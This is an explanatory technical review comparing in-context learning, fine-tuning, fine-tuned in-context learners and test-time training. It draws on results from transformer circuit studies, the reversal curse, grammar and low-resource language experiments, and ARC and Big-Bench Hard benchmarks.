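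A transformer has two good ways to predict the next symbol in a sequence such as A B A C A B A. It can count what has followed A so far, which is B twice and C once, and give B a probability of two in three. This works for any chain, including a new one. It can also work out which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities. Suppose it knows two equally common chains that differ only in what follows A, which is B 90% of the time in one and C 90% of the time in the other. The sequence is nine times as likely under the first chain, so the predicted probability of B is 82%. Recognising the chain takes a shorter sequence than counting, but it gives wrong predictions on a chain that was not in training.

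The trained transformers did the counting with an induction head. For recognition they used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages the vectors over the sequence. The last feed-forward network then turns the average into a prediction. The average behaves much like a function vector. When the researchers inserted the average from one chain's sequence into another chain's sequence, the transformer made predictions for the first chain.

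Which circuit formed depended on K:

| Number of training chains | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognition only; it failed on new chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting at first, then recognition after long training |
| Above about 7,000 | Counting, permanently |

The lower threshold depends on whether the transformer forms an induction head before it memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in both processes. Slowing the induction head's training roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the transformer to identify chains raised it tenfold.

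The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the model can store. In a stripped-down model, the threshold rose steeply with the length of the averaged vector, and it fell by a factor of ten when one layer was removed from the network that reads this vector. The estimate of 7,000 for the upper threshold is less certain than the estimate for the lower one, because it is extrapolated from how long the transformers took to start memorising. A second method gave about 5,000.

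When the averaged vector was long enough and the data diverse enough, however, the recognition circuit could also generalise to new chains, because the vector could then hold the transition probabilities themselves. So finding a function vector in a language model does not show that the model is only recognising a task.

The thresholds apply to one tiny transformer, so they can't be used to estimate how many tasks a language model needs. The results are more useful for showing that one architecture can learn either solution, and that the same model can switch between them as training continues. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which introduced this setting, concludes that ICL is a mixture of algorithms and that claims about it may not hold in every setting.

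Language models differ in a similar way. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts in which the nearest example suggested one answer and a rule spread across the prompt suggested another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the others preferred the answer that followed the rule, and these models were also more accurate.

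### What the accounts imply for prompting or training

For a user with a few examples, each account makes a different prediction.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the examples | Prompting and fine-tuning give similar answers, and order hardly matters | Failed in LLaMA-7B |
| Implicit weight change | One fixed weight change can stand in for a prompt, but only approximately | Held in a one-layer regression model |
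| Inference over known tasks | A few examples are enough for a familiar task, even with poor labels, while a new task needs training | Held for random labels in older models; failed for flipped labels and new formulas in larger ones |
| Competing circuits | Whether a prompt can teach a new rule depends on the model's training | Held in small transformers, and fits the differences between language models |

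The failure of the first prediction matters most in practice because users cannot assume that fine-tuning on a set of examples will turn out the same way as putting them in the prompt. Fine-tuning may still be worth trying after prompting gives a poor result, and it may need more examples than a successful prompt did.

For a familiar task such as sorting complaints from praise, a few typical examples, or none, should be enough, as the Bayesian account implies. The account also implies that an invented rule, such as the one that sends messages to the East or West desk, calls for going straight to training, but that is too pessimistic for large models. The circuit account is a reason to try the prompt on several models first, since one may copy the nearest example where another follows the rule.

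Training can also improve how a model uses its prompt. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on exercises, built from rewritten real documents, that define terms and then use them. The models became more accurate on prompts that gave labels a new meaning. A developer who expects many small tasks with unusual rules could train a model once on such exercises and then teach it each rule through the prompt.

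## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same examples

In the LLaMA-7B experiments, fine-tuning needed 512 examples to be about as accurate as prompting with eight or fewer. Other researchers have found that with only 16 examples fine-tuning is just as good as prompting, or that with 150 it is clearly better. Part of this disagreement comes from comparisons that favoured one method.

### What a fair comparison needs

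Both methods should start from the same model and the same examples. Otherwise a difference in accuracy may come from model size or the amount of data. They should also get a similar amount of tuning. Prompting depends on the wording and on the number and order of examples, while fine-tuning depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. A researcher who tries ten prompts but only one training run makes prompting look better than it is.

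The tests should include both cases that resemble the examples and cases that differ from them systematically. In the invented company, the shortcut of sending every message with a price to the East desk works on most messages like the examples, but it would usually fail on a batch where most messages have a price but no date.

Most studies behind the claim that ICL generalises better out of distribution compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one, according to *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023). One of them compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, which has a five-hundredth as many weights, and also gave the smaller model far more examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies that favoured ICL also fine-tuned for only one to five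 epochs.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They used 16 examples for each method and drew ten different sets. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the out-of-distribution test they used HANS, a dataset that tests whether a model relies on words the two sentences share. A model that does would wrongly conclude from "the judge thanked the nurse" that the nurse thanked the judge.

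Prompting and fine-tuning had similar in-distribution accuracy. On HANS, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher than prompting for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights, and the two scored about the same at 30 billion. Fine-tuning's poor reputation therefore came largely from earlier researchers' use of small models.

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did better even at 30 billion weights. That result seems to depend on how they chose among the versions of the model saved during training. Fine-tuning came out ahead when they picked the version that scored best on HANS itself, but not when they picked by in-distribution accuracy. They show that 50 out-of-distribution examples are enough to choose well, but someone with only 16 examples in total would not have those 50.

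### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the methods on a different problem, drawing conclusions from new facts. They mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The facts were fictional, so the model could not have learned them in pre-training.

One dataset came from the 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues that named the reversal curse, the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B. For example, the training text might state that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model gets the description and must choose the right name over three wrong ones. Gemini's accuracy was close to perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after plain fine-tuning on the same text.

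Guessing would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing. For some other celebrities, the training text put the description first and the name last. The fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, because fine-tuning had trained it to produce them. With different wrong answers, it might have scored closer to 25%, so the size of the gap partly reflects the design of the test.

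The reversal curse occurs because a gradient step on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't train the model to produce A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the curse and found that they need to make the model predict A as well. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately. When "A is B" is in the prompt, both A and B are in the cache, so attention can find either one from the other.

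*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every swap of A and B is a valid reversal. "Dogs are mammals" implies "mammals include dogs", but not "mammals are dogs".

The gap was smaller on the other datasets:

- **Comparisons:** The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose between "less" and "more" for the reverse. ICL still did better, but by less. Invented words may have made the long prompt harder to use, since ICL also got worse when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.
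- **Syllogisms:** From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and ICL did much better than fine-tuning.
- **A structured world:** The researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. ICL did moderately better on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. Knowing that eagles have wings, for instance, helps to place them among birds.
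- **Held-out categories:** For some categories in this world, the articles gave only the larger group they belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. ICL was barely better than fine-tuning.

For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model had trouble with longer prompts. The documents repeated many facts, so this may have left out little information, but fine-tuning still used more data. Model size also mattered. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ICL did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

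Most of these tests measure what a model can infer from documents, which is not the usual few-shot problem of learning a task from solved cases. One preliminary experiment came closer to that problem, using a made-up procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions in which, for example, sin becomes "meep". ICL generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but adding more hardly changed its score, while fine-tuning kept improving.

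### Training on inferences made in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues used ICL to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it might produce "glon are less dangerous than femp", which lets the fine-tuned model practice the direction missing from the original text. They also put the entire training set in a prompt and had the model take one document at a time and write out what followed from it and the others. They then fine-tuned on the original text together with all these inferences.

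This fine-tuning nearly matched ICL on the celebrity dataset and often beat it on the other datasets. It takes more computation before use, but the facts no longer have to be in the prompt.

A follow-up suggests that the model learns the added conclusions without getting better at drawing new ones. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts, adding inferences to only one, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026). On the other set, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. They suspect that even the first set's gain on strict reversals came from inferences that matched the test questions exactly.

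They had more success teaching the model to reason before it answers. They first fine-tuned it on chains of thought in which another model recalled relevant facts and reasoned from them. Then they used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This skill carried over to the second set of facts. On strict reversals, however, the model had to recall possible names and check each one, and its accuracy stayed well below ICL's.

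### Learning a grammar

Ghosh and colleagues used strings from invented grammars to avoid facts and meaning. In one grammar, a 7 always follows an 8, and higher-level rules determine the order of longer blocks of digits. They tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights and gave no instructions, so the wording of a prompt could not favour either method.

The comparison of prompting and fine-tuning measured how well a model separates correct strings from strings with one symbol added, removed or replaced. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random correct string gets a higher probability than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Comparing a string's probability under the two methods would be misleading, because a long prompt and a change of weights can each shift all the probabilities.

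With 512 strings, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. ICL results varied far more between models. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, ICL averaged 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but only 0.59 for Llama 3, and the older Llama 2 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B. Given the same number of strings, fine-tuning beat ICL in most models, and its lead grew as strings were added. ICL nearly matched fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

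ICL performance also depended on which symbols the grammar used. With the same rules, ICL in Qwen2.5 7B did worst when the symbols were tokens that are very rare in pre-training text, while fine-tuning was less affected. This fits the earlier finding that even plain copying is less reliable with rare tokens.

For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. Fine-tuning and ICL then did about equally well, and both did well only on the grammar with a single changed rule. Despite the tie, Ghosh and colleagues recommend ICL for such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets that Mosbach and colleagues had used, they found that fine-tuning generalised better. Results on one kind of unfamiliar input are therefore a poor guide to results on another.

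The comparison also covered inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern each method tends to pick up. If the two methods learn alike, the same strings should be easy or hard to predict under both. The correlation in difficulty between the methods was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The methods start out similar and diverge as they learn the grammar better. These results cover only base models and full fine-tuning, so instruction-tuned models or LoRA adapters may behave differently.

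### Languages the model barely knows

*Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (Toukmaji and Flanigan, 2025) compares ways to adapt three mainly English models to Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. Few-shot prompts, either in the original language or machine-translated into English, usually did much better than three methods that involved further training.

That is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it sounds, because the researchers trained the models on general text in the language or on translated instructions, not on examples of the test tasks. They then gave every model few-shot prompts. The trained models more often replied with something other than a permitted label, and they became worse at predicting text in the language. Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older abilities. Their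 study shows that further training can damage ICL, which matters to anyone who plans to train a model first and prompt it afterwards.

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, fine-tuned models to sort sentences in 20 languages into seven topics. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy above 60% for languages in Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic script. For Santali, which has its own script, a fine-tuned DeepSeek model scored just below the 25% that comes from always choosing the most common topic. The script was rare in the model's pre-training data, and the model split nearly every character into raw bytes. As a result, it overfitted, learning the training sentences but nothing that carried over to new ones.

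A prompt can help in such cases by supplying what the model lacks. Adding one similar Santali sentence to the prompt, with its English translation but no topic label, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by 36 points. The comparison with fine-tuning is unequal, though, because fine-tuning used the whole training set while the prompts held only a few examples.

### Fine-tuning a model to use its examples

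The two methods also work together. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on prompts that already contained examples. To train on one complaint, for instance, they would put several other labelled complaints before it. This trains the model both to do the task and to use examples, and the prompt includes examples again when the model answers new queries.

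The table shows the average accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 models on the 23 tasks of Big-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for language models in 2022.

| Model and number of examples | Prompting only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 30 examples | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 9B, 30 examples | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 27B, 30 examples | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 2B, about 150 examples | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
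| 9B, about 150 examples | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27B, about 150 examples | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning with 30 examples but much less accurate with 150, because it gained nothing from the extra data. Combining the two was best throughout, and Bornschein and colleagues estimate that it needs between a third and a tenth as many examples for the same accuracy. With 30 examples, the 9B model using both methods also beat the 27B model using only prompting.

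The difference was largest on a task called Parity-20, in which the model reads 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. With 300 examples in the prompt, the 27B model got fewer than about 2% of the sequences completely right. Fine-tuning needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, and combining the two needed about 30.

Some of the combination's advantage may come from formatting. Hyperbaton, one of the 23 tasks, has two possible answers, yet the fine-tuned 2B model averaged 1.4% over training. A score that far below chance suggests the model rarely answered in the right form. The combined method averaged 85.2%, probably in part because the examples showed what an answer looks like. The prompts also had no instructions, so all the prompting-only scores may be lower than they would be with a well-written prompt.

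The method is practical for people with little data, who can rarely spare examples for choosing the learning rate and the number of epochs. Bornschein and colleagues have the model answer each new example before training on it. They then choose the settings with the best running score, and every example still goes into training. With 150 examples, using the same settings for all tasks instead lowered the 9B model's score by 9.5 points with fine-tuning alone and by 1.0 with the combination. LoRA adapters did about as well as training all the weights, and did better for fine-tuning alone with 30 examples.

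Translation was an exception. The combination only slightly improved translation from English into Kurdish, and both kinds of fine-tuning made translation into English slightly worse. However, *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) found that examples in the prompt further improved fine-tuned models' translation from English into ten low-resource languages.

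The examples used in training prompts affect how a model learns to use examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on translation. Models trained with random examples learned to ignore them, and when a close match was available they did worse than models trained with no examples. Models trained only with close matches did poorly when no match was available, and were more likely to copy from the examples. Training on a mixture of random, similar and mixed prompts avoided both problems. Bornschein and colleagues drew their examples at random, so a company that plans to add corrected cases to the prompt later should use the mixture instead.

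### Why the results conflict less than they seem

A result by Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, helps to put these findings together. They measure how much the examples improve a model's predictions on new queries, in bits, and prove that the average gain has the same three parts for prompting and for fine-tuning:

gain = information stored about the query + correction of the model's starting guesses − loss from using the information badly

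The second part includes learning which answers are allowed, and both prompting and fine-tuning can achieve it. If all the examples fit in the prompt, the cache keeps all the information in them, so fine-tuning cannot store more. Fine-tuning can perform better only if the prompted model uses that information badly.

Fine-tuning seems to help with parity because the 300 examples contain the rule but the model cannot infer it from the prompt. Grammars look like a milder case, with large differences between models. In both tasks, the test resembles the training examples, so repeated training on them helps. Prompting works better for reversals, because the model can easily use facts in the prompt in either direction, while fine-tuning trains it in only one.

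The amount of data explains much of the remaining disagreement. Fine-tuning and prompting performed similarly with 16 examples in the OPT study and with 30 in the larger Gemma models, and fine-tuning was clearly better with 150. The LLaMA-7B result is still an outlier, though poor formatting may explain part of it.

### A decision rule

The thresholds below are rough. They rest mainly on the Gemma 2 results, and those models date from 2024.

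| Situation | Start with | Change course if |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 30 examples | Prompting | Accuracy is too low and better examples do not help; then try fine-tuning with examples in the prompt |
| 100 or more examples, and new queries resemble them | Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | It barely beats the prompt alone, as in translation |
| New facts that users will ask about in many ways | The facts in the prompt | They do not fit; then fine-tune on the facts together with the inferences users are likely to need |
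| A language or script the model hardly knows | Prompting, with translations of similar sentences | The model already handles the language fairly well; then fine-tune |

With 30 to 100 examples, both methods are worth trying. The company with 16 messages for each job should begin with a prompt. If it later collects 150 labelled messages for the East and West desks, it should fine-tune and compare the result with its best prompt. The choice can also depend on the cost of each method and on whether the company can take gradient steps at inference.

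The comparison should use messages that neither method has seen, including some of the awkward ones with a price but no date. Chlon and Huang describe a test that can keep the comparison short. For each message, the company compares the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to the correct desk. If the prompted model gives it 80% and the fine-tuned model 40%, prompting gains one bit. The company can stop as soon as the evidence clearly favours one method, and the chance of declaring a winner when there is none stays below a limit it chooses, such as 5%. In trials with GPT-2, a much older model, the test picked the better method about 97% of the time. If the test reaches no verdict, the company can keep the prompt, which is easier to update when the office rule changes.

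## Training on the examples at test time

In the Gemma 2 tests, the most accurate method was fine-tuning a model on prompts that already contained examples. Test-time training (TTT) works similarly, but the training starts only when the task arrives and uses only the examples that come with it. Akyürek and colleagues developed the best-known version for puzzles with two to seven demonstrations each, usually too few for ordinary fine-tuning to beat a prompt.

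### Six training prompts from three examples

A model that trains directly on three input-output pairs can learn to write [4, 3] after [3, 9, 4] without learning the rule. To prevent this, Akyürek and colleagues hide one demonstration at a time and train the model to predict its output from the others. They also vary the order of the demonstrations that remain. With its third demonstration included, the list task gives six of these leave-one-out prompts:

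| Demonstrations in the prompt, in order | Input to solve | Target |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 9, 4] → [4, 3], then [7, 2, 5] → [5, 2] | [9, 5, 1] | [1, 5] |
| [7, 2, 5] → [5, 2], then [3, 9, 4] → [4, 3] | [9, 5, 1] | [1, 5] |
| [3, 9, 4] → [4, 3], then [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5] | [7, 2, 5] | [5, 2] |
| [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5], then [3, 9, 4] → [4, 3] | [7, 2, 5] | [5, 2] |
| [7, 2, 5] → [5, 2], then [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5] | [3, 9, 4] | [4, 3] |
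| [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5], then [7, 2, 5] → [5, 2] | [3, 9, 4] | [4, 3] |

A model that tends to sort the remaining numbers would answer the first two prompts with [5, 1], and training on those prompts makes [1, 5] more probable. The targets of the other four prompts fit both sorting and reversing, so training on them does not correct this tendency.

The method gets more out of the same prompts by also training the model to predict the outputs of the demonstrations. It minimises

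L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ)

where j runs from the second pair in the prompt to the hidden one at the end. In the ARC experiments, the sum leaves out the first pair because nothing before it shows the rule. In the third and fifth prompts, [9, 5, 1] comes second, so the model now has to predict [1, 5] there too. Four of the six prompts then teach it to reverse.

The number of possible prompts equals the number of ways to order all the demonstrations, which is 6 for three demonstrations but over 3.6 million for ten. With larger sets, the method therefore samples a few dozen orders.

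Three demonstrations still contain only three different answers. To add variety, Akyürek and colleagues transform whole puzzles in ways that keep them consistent, such as by rotating every grid or swapping colours throughout. In the list task, adding 10 to every number would also add variety, turning the first demonstration into [13, 19, 14] → [14, 13].

With the training prompts ready, the method has four steps:

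1. Add a new LoRA adapter to the frozen model and train it on the prompts. For the grid puzzles, this meant up to 250 prompts and two passes through them.
2. Put all the original demonstrations back in the prompt, add the query, and have the adapted model solve several transformed copies of this prompt. With 10 added to every number, [6, 1, 8, 2] becomes [16, 11, 18, 12], and the right answer is [12, 11, 16].
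3. Undo each transformation, which turns that answer back into [2, 1, 6], and take a vote. The three most common answers under each transformation go into a final count, and the top two become the model's two attempts.
4. Discard the adapter and start again for the next puzzle.

### Results on ARC

The puzzles came from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 squares, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. The solver gets two attempts and must get every square right.

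An ordinary Llama model solves almost none of these puzzles, so Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on a large set of artificial puzzles, some from generator programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. A model fine-tuned this way scores 18.3% in the table below when the demonstrations are in its prompt. BARC, a system from another research group, combines a model that predicts grids directly with one that writes programs.

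| System | Score on ARC's 400 public validation puzzles |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B model, prompting only | 18.3% |
| The same model with TTT | 47.1% |
| BARC's grid-predicting model with BARC's own form of TTT | 39.3% |
| BARC's grid-predicting model with the TTT described here | 53.0% |
| The previous system together with BARC's program writer | 61.9% or 62.8% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

The gain from 18.3% to 47.1% comes from both training and voting over transformed puzzles, so training alone may account for less than 29 points. Akyürek and colleagues tuned the settings on 80 of the 400 puzzles, so the settings may suit this set unusually well. The researchers also warn that the models may have seen the public puzzles in pre-training. The combined system scored 47.5% in an official test on hidden puzzles. The researchers suggest that these differ more from the training data than the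 public ones do.

One paper reports both scores for the combined system, 61.9% in the text and 62.8% in the table of results. This comparison gives partial credit for puzzles with several test grids, so a score need not equal a whole number of puzzles. The two scores differ by less than four puzzles, and both are slightly above the average person's.

Another figure in the paper is more misleading. It gives the smallest model's improvement as "5% → 29%", but these appear to be numbers of puzzles solved out of 80. The paper elsewhere describes a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop, which is correct only if the full method solved 29. The improvement would then be from about 6% to 36%, but this still doesn't match the opening chart, which shows a gain of 27.5 points, or 22 puzzles instead of 24.

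Read as counts, the results for the one-billion-weight model show what each part of the method contributes:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the demonstrations' outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on bare input-output pairs | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |
| Prompting only | 5 |

The transformations matter most. They depend on knowing that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still a valid puzzle, which the examples don't show. Many tasks have no equivalent transformations. For instance, swapping words in a customer's complaint could change which desk should handle it.

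### Results on Big-Bench Hard

Big-Bench Hard (BBH) better shows what TTT can do without such transformations. Its 27 tasks include ordering adjectives, closing nested brackets and recommending films. Akyürek and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten random examples of each task, with no preliminary fine-tuning, and averaged the results over five draws of examples.

| Method | Average accuracy on BBH |
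|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Training on bare input-output pairs | 51.5% |
| TTT with leave-one-out prompts | 57.8% |
| The same, with a single order of examples | 55.7% |
| The same, with no training on the demonstrations' outputs | 54.4% |

Training on bare pairs was only one point better than prompting, so nearly all of the gain depended on training the model to use its examples. The researchers wrote their own scoring code after finding that existing scripts misread zero-shot answers, so formatting probably explains less of this gain than it did in some earlier comparisons.

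The change in accuracy varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose by at least 5 points on nine tasks, and by 20 to 50 points on a few of them, including bracket matching. It changed by less than 2 points on thirteen others. On evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "not (True and False)", it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

The evidence is mixed for Akyürek and colleagues' suggestion that TTT helps with regular patterns but not with step-by-step computation. Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic hardly changed, as they would expect, but it rose by at least 5 points on a task that also takes several steps, keeping track of seven objects as people swap them. The demonstrations in all these tests showed answers without any working, so the results are weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning.

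### ARC in late 2026

These ARC scores are now mainly of historical interest. The same paper already lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Later competitions used ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games launched in March 2026 with no stated rules or goal.

Scores on both rose sharply in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the competition that ended in December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-3 competition was 72.56%. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a term that also covers methods that don't change the model's weights.

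*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems, whose agents write and test a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system does not train any weights on the games. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

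Testing a program against the demonstrations can partly replace leave-one-out training. In the list task, a program that sorts the remaining numbers would fail on [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5], so the agent could reject it without a gradient step. This requires a model that writes programs well, which the Llama models in the 2024 experiments did not have to do.

Commercial models have also improved on ARC-AGI-3 through better use of context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to keeping GPT-5.6's earlier reasoning and condensing the context as it grows. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had unmodified Claude models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99%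 on the public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on non-public games in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry notes forward. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with a different set-up, called a provider adapter.

Small, cheap systems still train at test time. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the demonstrations from all the puzzles, including the test puzzles. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

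### Why training can add to prompting

As with fine-tuning, training on examples that already fit in the prompt can help only if the model uses them poorly there. Two theories from 2025 describe how this could happen.

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, study tasks that reduce the input to one number and then apply a curve to it:

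y = σ(β · x) + noise

Both the direction β and the curve σ change from task to task. One task might square the sum of the inputs and another might cube it, so inputs that add up to 3 would give 9 in the first task and 27 in the second. In a one-layer transformer, the examples change what attention passes to the next part of the network, but that part applies the same curve in every task. In earlier analyses of prompting in this setting, the error did not shrink to zero as the number of examples grew.

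With TTT, the transformer first uses the examples to estimate β, through a LoRA-style change to its attention weights, and then retrains the next part of the network to fit σ. Kuwataka and Suzuki prove that, beyond the noise, the remaining error is at most of the order of

1/√m + √(r^1.5 / N)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the width of the network, N is the number of examples and r is the number of dimensions in which β can vary. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the second term.

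The proof applies to large numbers of examples, with N at least some power of r. The method it analyzes also removes the examples from the prompt before the model answers. Kuwataka and Suzuki point out that keeping them, as other TTT methods do, is more efficient when data is scarce but leaves a lasting error when data is plentiful. The theorem therefore shows that gradient steps can teach this kind of transformer something a prompt may not, but it does not guarantee a gain from three or ten examples.

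The other theory concerns limited capacity. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Training on a few related examples lets the model get the relevant concepts right by sacrificing accuracy on others that don't matter for the current query.

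A simplified example in the paper shows how much error the overlap can cause. If a model compresses d₁ concepts into d₂ dimensions at random, a single linear formula for all inputs has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With 1,000 concepts in 100 dimensions, the error is 0.9, barely better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. A formula for one small neighbourhood of similar inputs needs only a few of the concepts, and its error is inversely proportional to the number of examples there.

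Hübotter and colleagues tested the idea by retraining the last layer of an image classifier for each test image, using the 50 most similar images from its original training set. The classifier had already trained on those images, so new information cannot explain any improvement. Accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, rose from 78.3% to 79.4%. As the theory predicts, each retrained version improved only on images similar to its test image. On handwritten digits, the original classifier was 98.6% accurate, but ten of the retrained versions averaged 36.4% on the whole test set.

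The gain from TTT also shrank as models grew, both for images and for predicting text. Those experiments used neighbours from a large dataset, not a handful of demonstrations, so their link to few-shot tasks is indirect. The ARC results partly fit this pattern. Before TTT, the Llama model with three billion weights did better than the one with one billion, but after TTT they solved equally many puzzles. A user with a large modern model may therefore gain less than the 2024 results suggest.

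### Training the cache instead of the weights

Gradient steps can also improve the stored form of the examples. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) run the demonstrations through the model once, as in ordinary prompting, then train the resulting keys and values in the KV cache while keeping the model's weights frozen.

Training works through the demonstrations one by one. When the model has to produce the output for [9, 5, 1], a mask hides that demonstration's keys and values so that the model cannot copy the answer. The gradient step adjusts the cached keys and values of the other two demonstrations to make [1, 5] more probable. Training also drops cached tokens at random, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any one of them. For a new query, the model attends to the whole adjusted cache.

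Lu and colleagues compared this method with prompting and TTT on four sets of tasks, using a different model for each set. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Accuracy, % | 26 language tasks (GPT-2) | MMLU (Llama 3.2 3B) | BBH (Llama 3 8B) | ARC (Llama 3.2 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 42.8 | 40.1 | 51.7 | 13.5 |
| TTT | 44.1 | 43.6 | 57.8 | 23.8 |
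| Context Tuning | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| TTT, then Context Tuning | 47.6 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 25.8 |

Context Tuning matched TTT on every benchmark in at most half the training time. Combining the two methods was clearly better only on the 26 language tasks. On MMLU and BBH, the extra gain was smaller than the usual variation between draws of examples.

Lu and colleagues used no transformations or voting, and TTT still raised accuracy on ARC from 13.3% to 23.8%. Training therefore helps by itself, although much less than the full procedure did in the earlier results.

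Starting from the demonstrations also improves accuracy. On BBH, Context Tuning reached 57.9%. Prefix tuning, which trains the same number of keys and values but does not start them from the demonstrations, reached 52.8%. In one ARC puzzle, the model with the ordinary cache used red to complete crosses, as the puzzle required, but it also painted over black squares. After 200 training steps on the cache, it no longer painted over them.

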